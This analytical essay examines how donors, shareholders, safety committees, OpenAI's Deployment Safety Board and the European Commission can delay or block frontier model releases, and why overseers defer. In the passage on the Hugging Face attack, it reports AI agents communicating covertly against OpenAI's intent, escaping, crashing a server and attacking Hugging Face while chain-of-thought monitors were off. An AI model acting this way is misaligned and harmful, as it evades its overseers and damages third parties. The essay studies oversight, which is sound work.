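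The January ruling helps donors, but it comes from a single trial court and other courts need not follow it. The time limit may matter more in practice. Musk argued that OpenAI had moved away from its promise gradually, so he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023. That argument failed, which suggests that a donor who waits for conclusive proof may sue too late. A developer that changes slowly could benefit from this even without planning to.

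Few developers have donors who could bring such a case. Anthropic, for example, raised its money by selling shares to investors. A donor may also have other motives for suing. Musk owned a competing AI company, and CBS News reported that OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A self-interested competitor's complaint may still be valid, and a competitor may be the only outsider willing to pay for years of litigation.

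### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and at the time of the Musk verdict OpenAI was expected to list later in 2026. A listed company has to publish its certificate, describe the rights attached to its shares and file its material contracts, though it can redact parts of them. The public could then learn more about how stockholders can override Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI might also have to publish the contract that defines the SSC's powers, if it counts as material.

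More shareholders could also sue. In a listed PBC, a group with shares worth $2 million can bring a claim that the directors failed to balance the company's purposes, even if those shares are far less than 2% of the total. Listing would lower the minimum for OpenAI from about $17 billion to $2 million. A pension fund or a group of concerned individuals could easily meet that, though they would still have to overcome the courts' lenient standard for directors' decisions.

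A listing would also make the financial cost of caution more visible. At OpenAI's May valuation, a 5% fall in the share price after a delayed release would wipe out about $43 billion. PBC directors could lawfully accept that loss, and OpenAI's directors would have to ignore it when deciding a safety issue. But executives and employees who own shares would immediately see the value of their holdings fall. Issuing new shares could also reduce the nonprofit's voting power. If its stake fell from 26% to 20%, removing a director without its support would take about 83% of the other shareholders' votes, down from 90%.

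Investors who lose money because a company misled them about its safety practices could sue for their losses. The company's lawyers can reduce that risk by warning investors in advance that its safety policies may change.

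## Bodies that can delay or block a model release

Corporate charters and trusts influence a release mostly by determining who the directors are and what they may consider. A developer can also make a person or body a veto holder, with formal power to block the release itself. How much a veto holder constrains the developer depends largely on whether the release can go ahead when they do nothing.

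### Four powers and the default

A body that reviews new models may have the power to advise the developer, or to delay, block or approve a release. Management can ignore its advice. A delay lasts for a limited period, after which the developer may release the model. A block has no such limit, but the body has to impose it in time. If a release requires the body's approval, the developer has to wait until the body agrees.

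| Power | If the body does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The release goes ahead | OpenAI's SSC when it began in 2024 |
| Delay | The release goes ahead | The European Commission's interim orders |
| Block | The release goes ahead | OpenAI's board under the company's 2023 safety plan |
| Approve | The release waits | The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, at least on paper |

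Under OpenAI's plan of December 2023, an advisory group would send its safety reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. ETV Bharat reported that the leadership would then decide, and the board could reverse the decision. So the board would have had to read the report, see a problem and vote, perhaps after the model was public. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo what people have already done with it or recall weights it has published.

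Suppose a developer plans ten releases a year, and a reviewer who studied them all would object to two. The reviewer has time to study only seven before their launch dates. If releases go ahead unless the reviewer objects, three go out unexamined, and on average the reviewer would have stopped 0.6 of them. If every release needs approval, none goes out unexamined, but three have to wait, and on average the reviewer would have approved 2.4 of them.

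What happens when the reviewer doesn't respond also affects how the developer treats the reviewer. If the release can then go ahead, the developer gains by sending its test results late and badly organized, whereas if the release stays blocked, the developer has a reason to send them early and to pay for more reviewers. A rule requiring approval can still fail if the reviewer approves everything to clear a backlog. A deadline for answering would help impatient developers, but the reviewer would keep the power to block a release by not approving it only if a missed deadline counted as a refusal.

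### The Safety and Security Committee's formal powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could at first only advise. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards and then make recommendations to the full board, according to Fortune (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee with three other directors, so he was helping to review his own company's practices.

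The California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum describes a much stronger committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get and anything else they get about safety and security, so what he learns this way depends on how well management keeps the directors informed.

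Paragraph 9 of the memorandum requires a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee an "effective approval right" over the actions of OpenAI's public benefit corporation relating to safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Most reviewers who check compliance with a policy could not stop a model that complies with it.

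The memorandum doesn't list which actions need the committee's approval, though requiring the PBC to get consent before acting seems stronger than the power to halt. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which refers to practice before the restructuring of October 2025. If the committee used to approve only major launches, the contract may require no more than that. The word "effective" could also mean that the committee can stop an action by objecting, not that each action needs its approval.

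It is also unclear how far these powers reach before a release. The SSC oversees processes for "model development and deployment", and training is part of development. On a broad reading, the approval right also covers both, so OpenAI would need the committee's consent to start or continue a dangerous training run. On a narrower reading, the committee reviews how OpenAI trains models but can stop only their release. The phrase "up to and including halting the release" supports the narrower reading, since it presents halting a release as the strongest measure available. Internal use by staff might count as deployment, but few people would call it a release.

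The narrower reading would leave out both the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape, since neither involved a release. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract, or just the part that lists which decisions need approval.

If the PBC released a model without the required consent, the nonprofit would have to enforce the contract against a company whose board has almost the same members as its own. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general could step in if the committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. The group thinks part-time directors can't realistically be expected to use these powers well without full-time staff and outside experts. It wants the attorneys general to require that each important decision be recorded in writing when it is made.

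### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, established the processes of a joint approval body, the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment". The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies used this process for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

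The board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, business partners that both expected to profit from the models. Each company could still check the other by objecting to a hasty product launch, but this required both to bring their launches to the board.

In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 quietly on users in India through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* recounts this from an April 2026 New Yorker report. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. In early 2023, when people asked about strange behaviour by Bing's chatbot, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement neither confirms nor rules out a GPT-4 test in 2022.

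OpenAI's own directors also had trouble learning what the board had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations surrounding Altman's dismissal, including that he had kept silent about the India test.

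Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She said his statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She was under oath, but she had fallen out with Altman, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes her complaint that he had "undermined" her. The court dismissed Musk's claims because he filed them too late, and it did not need to decide whether her account was right.

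### Launches that fall outside the gate

If Murati's account is accurate, Altman only needed colleagues to believe that the model was outside the board's scope, and didn't need to overrule the board or persuade it that the model was safe. A board can't object to a model it never receives, and its record will show no refusal or override.

A developer can limit which launches need review without lying. It can call a launch a limited test, although a test on members of the public exposes them to the model much as a release would. It can treat a new feature as part of a model the reviewers have already approved, although letting a chatbot run code, for example, may add more risk than a new model would. It can also decide that a model isn't capable enough to need a review.

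OpenAI's 2025 reply to criticism of GPT-4.1 illustrates that last judgment. The company told CyberScoop that its safety framework focuses on deployments that have "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an earlier report on safeguards had not covered. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work on minor updates, but it requires somebody at OpenAI to decide whether a model might be dangerous before it has been tested for that.

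The simplest remedy is to let the reviewers decide what they review. The developer would notify them of every new model, major feature and outside test, and they could approve the minor ones in a day. If the developer's lawyers thought a launch was exempt, they would send the reviewers their reasons in writing before the launch. Murati could then have checked the claim about her company's legal department without comparing what two colleagues had told her. A contract with a partner such as Microsoft would need the same terms, because a developer that hands over a copy of its model may no longer be able to stop the partner from using it.

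### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a frontier model off the market across a whole continent. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. It can act in several ways:

1. **Request information.** Under *Article 91* of the act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and set a deadline. It has to state the purpose and the legal basis of the request.
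2. **Evaluate the model.** Under *Article 92*, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access.
3. **Request measures.** Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine.** The Commission first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.

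*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Few private reviewers can get such terms from a company that is free to refuse.

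In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only initial evidence that the developer has broken the act and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health. Unless the Commission intervenes, a developer can release a model without its permission.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the Commission's orders apply only within the EU, and a developer could respond by launching there later than elsewhere or not at all.

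Article 93 also gives developers a way to surrender discretion. If a company offers to reduce a risk while it is in talks with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, then reopen proceedings if the company breaks the commitment. An offer made under threat of a recall reveals little about the company's intentions, but once the offer is binding, the company can no longer drop it by amending a policy document.

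### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission's AI Office, which handles these cases, also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

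When asked in September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests for information. She thought developers' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

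The Commission's authority is weakest before release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal disputes.

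Even if the official is right, the Commission would gain authority over an internal model only when it was too late to prevent the escape. A developer could also argue that an interim order can't apply to a model it hasn't yet marketed, although the regulation explicitly allows orders that keep a model from reaching the market. Nobody has tested either argument in court. Models that were on the market before August 2025 are outside the Commission's enforcement powers until August 2027, according to PPC Land, though the most capable models are mostly newer.

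### Licensing in the United States

No American agency appears to have a general power to approve or block a frontier model before release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published frameworks and fines, and federal testers examine models by agreement with the developers. A judge could order a company to change its practices, but usually only after someone has shown that the company broke the law. California's attorney general has requested such an order in his suit against OpenAI.

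Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's consent before releasing a model, and the regulator could later withdraw it. Altman suggested an agency of this kind to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Amodei's November proposal would extend such control to training and internal use. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus makes the case by asking whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a future model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to one executive, but it doesn't show that a government agency would decide well.

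The agency would need a standard for granting a licence. Requiring proof of safety would stop almost every model, which is the problem Karnofsky raised about strict pledges. If the agency accepted the developer's own evidence, the licence would add little except official approval, which might make the public trust the model too much. The agency could begin with narrower requirements that are easier to check, such as secure weights and proper access for outside evaluators.

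Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. If, hypothetically, an application cost $20 million and took six months, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a new competitor might run out of money. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. But training a model of a given capability tends to get cheaper, so a dangerous model may eventually come from an exempt company, or from a foreign one that publishes the model's weights online.

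Another objection is that officials who can refuse a licence can use that power to punish a company that criticised them, or to demand access to its models for surveillance. They also have reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful model they delayed. Requiring officials to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would limit both problems but not solve them, because a company that needs its next licence may prefer not to sue.

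### Independent release boards

A developer could set up an independent release board by contract, without waiting for a law. An outside institution would appoint the board's members to fixed terms. The developer would pay for several years of their work in advance, so that it couldn't cut their budget if they refused a release. To avoid the Deployment Safety Board's problems, the contract would require the board's consent for each launch and let the board decide what counts as a launch.

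A board that could delay or block releases under a contract with the developer would have no power to compel testimony and wouldn't answer to any elected official. Its mistakes could be very expensive for the developer, so a careful company might want a right to appeal, or to override the board at a penalty. The company would also need a way to end the contract. Requiring a year's notice would prevent it from leaving in the middle of a dispute over one model and give outsiders time to ask why it was leaving.

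Several developers could share a board, which would spread the cost and make its members less dependent on any one company. The board would have to judge each company's models separately to limit the antitrust risk that Felstead describes. A company that created its own board would largely avoid that risk, but it would face delays that its rivals did not. A developer that accepted such a board now would therefore reveal more about its intentions than one that only campaigned for a licensing law, which would also slow its rivals.

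## Why holders of a veto often defer

A release board with secure funding and wide powers could still approve almost everything it reviewed. Its members would usually know less about a new model than the company that built it, and refusing a release could have serious personal consequences for them. Either of these can lead them to defer to the company.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal (say, a board of directors) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (say, the company's managers) recommends one. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, but both can investigate. If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves the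 agent's recommendation, as long as their aims are close enough, because she would probably choose worse on her own. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal could overrule him.

Before subtracting the effort of investigating, the principal can expect

benefit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, E and e are the chances that she and the agent learn the facts, and α is the fraction of B she expects to get from the agent's favourite project.

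Suppose, with invented figures, that a committee reviews a company's model releases. A release is worth 100 to the public if it has the safeguards the committee would have chosen, and 0, the same as no release, if it doesn't. The company always knows the facts (e = 1), and there is a 70% chance that its plan already includes those safeguards. The committee has time to understand one plan in five, which it corrects if necessary. If it approves the other four unread, the average value of a plan is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76. If it refuses every plan it hasn't understood, the average is 20. The committee does far better by deferring, even though it knows that three in ten of the plans it approves unread are worthless.

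This result depends on the assumption that a bad release is no worse than no release. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that an uninformed principal can still use her formal authority if some projects would harm her. Releasing a dangerous AI model could do harm, so the committee's best policy depends on how severe that harm would be.

| Value of a release without the right safeguards | Average if the committee approves what it hasn't understood | Average if it refuses what it hasn't understood |
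|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 20 |
| −100 | 52 | 20 |
| −300 | 4 | 20 |

With these figures, the committee should refuse what it doesn't understand once the harm to the public from a bad release would exceed about 233. It can do better still by approving only plans for which the company provides evidence that rules out the harmful case. The average then returns to 76 however bad that case is, and the committee still has to investigate only one plan in five itself. But it must be able to check the evidence, because assurances it has to take on trust would leave it no better off than having none.

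So deferring can be sensible for a minor update but reckless for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. The theoretical model also suggests two ways oversight can weaken without anyone intending it. The principal investigates less when she trusts the agent's aims and diligence more. And if their aims differ enough, the agent may tell her less because she can overrule him. A committee that gains a veto may therefore hear less from the company than it did when it could only advise.

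### Other reasons to give way

A committee that depends on the company for information or reappointment already has reason to defer. If the company also lends it staff, those staff have to criticise the work of colleagues they will later rejoin.

Company directors who also sit on the body that oversees the company may find it awkward to overrule themselves. They may also trust the company's plans because they helped make them, and so see less need to investigate.

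Part-time committee members have too little time for the work. Aghion and Tirole show that overseers with more to supervise learn less about each matter, and that they are more likely to approve a proposal without examining it when the decision is urgent. A committee at an AI developer may face both problems, since OpenAI released at least four major models between February and November 2026 while its rivals were also launching theirs. Adding members doesn't necessarily help, because each may leave the reading to the others. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may submit a proposal late to avoid scrutiny if the principal would dislike it, so a committee should be more suspicious of a file that arrives just before a launch.

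The blame for a mistaken refusal also tends to fall on the committee alone. If it delays a safe model by three months, employees and investors can see the lost sales, and nobody can prove the delay prevented any harm. If it approves a dangerous model, it can say it followed the advice of the company's experts. Unlike a licensing official, who has to fear the public's anger after a disaster, a committee inside a company mostly deals with people who lose money when a release is late.

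Finally, members may fear losing their veto if they use it. Suppose a committee values its future work at 100 and thinks any refusal carries a 20% chance that the company will abolish the committee. It would then refuse only to prevent harm greater than 20. A committee that saves its authority for important cases is not simply rubber-stamping, and Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only when it matters. But if the committee always expects a more important case later, it may never refuse anything.

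### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman has since testified that he was not trying to deceive the directors, according to California Insider.

The directors had doubted for some time whether they could rely on what they were told. Director Tasha McCauley testified in Musk v. Altman that the board had lacked confidence that it was well informed, Courthouse News reported. At the same trial, Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His answer addressed a hypothetical and doesn't establish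 what Altman did. But a board that can't trust its information can't properly review individual releases, so replacing the person who supplies that information is a drastic but logical response.

The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft made the board reverse itself within days. The threat worked because other people controlled what the company needed:

- **Employees** had the skills to build the models, and those with equity in OpenAI stood to lose much of its value if the company collapsed.
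- **Microsoft** supplied the computing power that OpenAI used, so staff who moved there could expect to continue their work.
- **Other investors** had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI needed their money to train future models, and they could withhold it.

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted as a director to dismiss Altman. He later signed the letter calling for Altman's return and, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Even someone who still thought the dismissal was right would have had that reason to give way. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have built similar models there, with no nonprofit board above them.

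In court, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board with one vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman said he had come back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

Most vetoes would meet less resistance than the board did in this episode. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's job, whereas few employees would resign over a model released six weeks late. The board also told the staff very little about its reasons, so even those who might have agreed had little basis for supporting it. A smaller measure and a fuller explanation might have worked better. Still, anyone who now serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knows that most of the directors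 who dismissed him lost their board seats.

### The SSC's requests for delay

The SSC has slowed some releases. According to Not For Private Gain, SSC chair Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or data before its final review. According to the group's summary, he added that the company had not pushed back.

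Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work, and the passage leaves out which models were delayed and for how long. The committee began work in 2024, so it made two formal requests in about two years. The lack of pushback could mean that management respected the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays management didn't mind. The informal requests may be better evidence of real oversight than the formal ones, because they suggest the committee sometimes waited for evidence instead of approving what it didn't understand.

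### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

The SSC's part in the events of summer 2026 is much less clear. Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart start communicating on an improvised message board. A team notices such messages that month but doesn't grasp their significance |
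| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then patches |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| Weekend of 11 July | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

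The decisions of 27 June and 7 July both concerned safety and security, which the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain says that nobody outside knows whether the committee took part in them or had heard of the earlier escapes. If it knew about the crash and accepted the restart three days later, it deferred on a serious matter. If nobody told it, its powers made no difference, and the problem lies in the rules about what staff must report to it.

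OpenAI has also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out, did not run on these evaluations. A committee with its own staff might have asked beforehand which dangerous tests lacked monitoring. Not For Private Gain argues that the disclosures strongly suggest OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. That may be right, although the warning signs are easier to see in a short table than they would have been for engineers dealing with many other alerts.

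After the attack, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. This is a natural task for the committee, but a full investigation would also have to cover what the committee knew in June and early July, and someone outside the committee should examine that part.

### The committee's members and resources

Nine of the OpenAI nonprofit's 11 directors, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring. The SSC consists of part-time directors of the nonprofit, so any member other than those two must sit on both boards.

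Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. Adam D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties give directors reasons to want OpenAI to grow quickly, though such ties are common on corporate boards and don't show that anyone approved a release for personal gain. Outsiders can't tell which of these directors, if any, serve on the SSC.

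In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC's role. But if the SSC relies on the corporation for its safety work, it has little means of checking that work.

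Changes inside the company can therefore affect what the committee learns. In July, the company reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Three safety employees whom OpenAI later dismissed wrote directly to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the way the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee has lost a source of information that doesn't pass through management.

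Christiano's appointment on 9 September probably strengthens the committee. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and can attend the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Someone with his background can understand a technical file faster and more easily notice what it leaves out. He also seems unlikely to take the company's judgment on trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates.

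Christiano's arrival also met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suspects the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That may be partly true, but OpenAI still gave a seat to someone who would embarrass it by resigning in protest. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far outsiders can verify very little of what the SSC does.

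### When few refusals are a good sign

A committee that rarely refuses anything may still be effective. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates as one measure of who has real authority. But they warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, since people drop projects they know will be rejected.

A strict committee and a deferential one can leave the same public record. Suppose a company plans 20 releases a year, four of them unsafe. If the committee is strict, the company fixes or abandons those four before submitting them, and the committee refuses none. If the committee is deferential, the company submits all 20 and the committee again refuses none, so the four unsafe models come out.

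OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example of anticipation. Its safety staff may have known that the SSC would object to a model that exceeded its instructions, or they may have stopped the release for their own reasons. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company says its September training pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That suggests management will sometimes accept a delay, but it doesn't show whether the committee played any part in the pause.

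Better data could help distinguish anticipation from deference:

| Evidence | If the company anticipates objections | If the committee defers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between the first plan and the final release | Staff often add safeguards because they expect the committee to ask for them | Staff rarely mention the committee's views |
| A second review of the same files by outside experts | The experts agree with nearly all the approvals | The experts would have delayed or refused several |
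| A stricter member joins | Objections rise at first, then fall as the company prepares better files | Little changes |
| Problems discovered after release | The files contained no sign of most of them | The files already described many of them |

The second review would be the most useful, because it doesn't depend on what anyone says about their motives. Ten files would be too few for precise statistics, but if independent experts would have refused three of them, the committee would need to explain its decisions. The reviewers could work under confidentiality agreements and publish only the totals. The practical obstacles may be manageable, since OpenAI has already started letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

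The public evidence about the SSC is limited, but the delays Kolter described suggest it takes some care over launches. The Hugging Face episode suggests it may learn too little about what happens between launches.

### Making deference less likely

The nonprofit could easily afford to give the committee its own staff. In March it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Forty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $40 million, or 4% of that minimum. The committee would have to hire and dismiss them itself, and they would need direct access to test results and incident reports. They could still come to share the company's outlook after years of working beside its engineers, so some turnover would be healthy.

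A single five-year term, with removal only for misconduct, would let members who worry about reappointment refuse a release without risking their seats. It would also keep a poorly chosen member in place for five years. The company and the nonprofit might still reduce the committee's powers, though they would have to notify California's attorney general before making a material change.

Published decisions would make such retaliation easier to see. The committee could report how many objections it made, how long each delay lasted, and whether the company gave it the evidence it asked for. It could publish each decision a few months later, with technical details removed. If the company cut the committee's powers soon after a refusal, outsiders could ask why. Staff might write less candidly in files that could become public, which is a reason to publish the committee's conclusions but not the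 files.

If the committee published its reasons, it could also win support from employees, who defeated the board in 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Some of them might defend a delay if they knew what the committee had found. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already require it to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and that report could include the committee's decisions.

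## What happened when other institutions handed over decisions

Nobody has tested whether fixed terms, separate staff or published decisions would make a committee at an AI developer less deferential. But governments have handed over decisions about interest rates, pollution and aircraft safety, and economists and official investigators have studied the results.

### The Bank of England

Until May 1997, Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor, decided interest rates after monthly meetings with the governor of the Bank of England. On 6 May, days after Labour won a general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the decision to the Bank. The Independent reported that he did so because people increasingly suspected ministers of setting rates for short-term political ends.

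A nine-member committee would now decide by majority vote and publish its minutes and votes. The government still chose the inflation target and could override the Bank in "extreme circumstances", a term it did not define.

Bond prices show what investors made of this. Britain sells ordinary bonds and index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Buyers of ordinary bonds want extra yield to cover the inflation they expect, so Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998), compared pairs of bonds with similar maturities. In simplified form,

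1 + ordinary yield = (1 + expected inflation) × (1 + index-linked yield).

If an ordinary bond yields 7.6% and an index-linked one yields 3.6% on top of inflation, investors expect inflation of about 3.9% a year. The table shows the changes in Spiegel's estimates, in percentage points.

| Bonds maturing in | Expected inflation on 2 May | Fall by 6 May | Fall from 28 April to 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
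| 2001 | 3.60% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2006 | 3.80% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

2 May was the last trading day before the announcement because of a holiday weekend. For the longest bonds, the fall by 6 May was about ten times the standard deviation of the changes over the preceding months. It meant investors expected prices in 2016 to be about 6% lower than they had expected the week before.

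Other events could explain part of the fall. Brown raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in the same speech, but analysts had expected a rise at least that large. Labour's election victory is a more serious rival explanation, but expected inflation moved by only about 0.01 points between 1 and 2 May, when the result became clear. Spiegel couldn't rule out a delayed reaction to the election. The two-week figures include the election, so the smaller figures are safer. They may be too low, because Labour had promised to reform the Bank and investors may have partly anticipated the change.

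Part of the fall may reflect less uncertainty about inflation, since investors want compensation for that uncertainty too. Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan, in *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, found a similar drop of about half a point in medium- and long-term interest rates. They described central bank independence as "one of the clearest signals available".

Inflation averaged 2% over the next 25 years, although it was approaching 10% by the end (Economics Observatory, 2022). The Bank doesn't deserve all the credit, because Britain had adopted an inflation target before 1997. Still, the low average fits the finding in *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) that independence reduces inflation much more in the long run than in the short run.

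### Independence in law and in practice

The British government mostly left the Bank of England alone after 1997, but a law granting independence doesn't guarantee that a government will do so. Many comparisons between countries measure only legal independence. Alesina and Summers, for example, studied 16 rich countries and found lower and steadier inflation where the central bank was more independent. According to a 2026 speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, their index reflects the bank's legal framework.

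In a 1992 study that included developing countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor. If the law gives a governor five years but each new finance minister appoints a replacement, the bank is probably not independent. They found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide. Turnover can mislead too, since a governor may keep the job for decades by always doing what the government wants.

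Outsiders could apply the same test to AI developers by recording how long people stay in senior safety posts and whether they leave soon after a disagreement. They would need to allow for term length. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a departure after a year means less than a governor leaving four years early. One resignation proves little, but repeated early departures should make outsiders doubt an arrangement even if its legal terms look strong.

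### What a developer can learn from the Bank

The Bank of England evidence is encouraging for AI developers that want their safety commitments to be believed. Investors responded within a day, even though Parliament had not yet passed the law, the Bank had no record of independent decisions, and the government kept some control. The reform also fits Rogoff's theory of the strict central banker.

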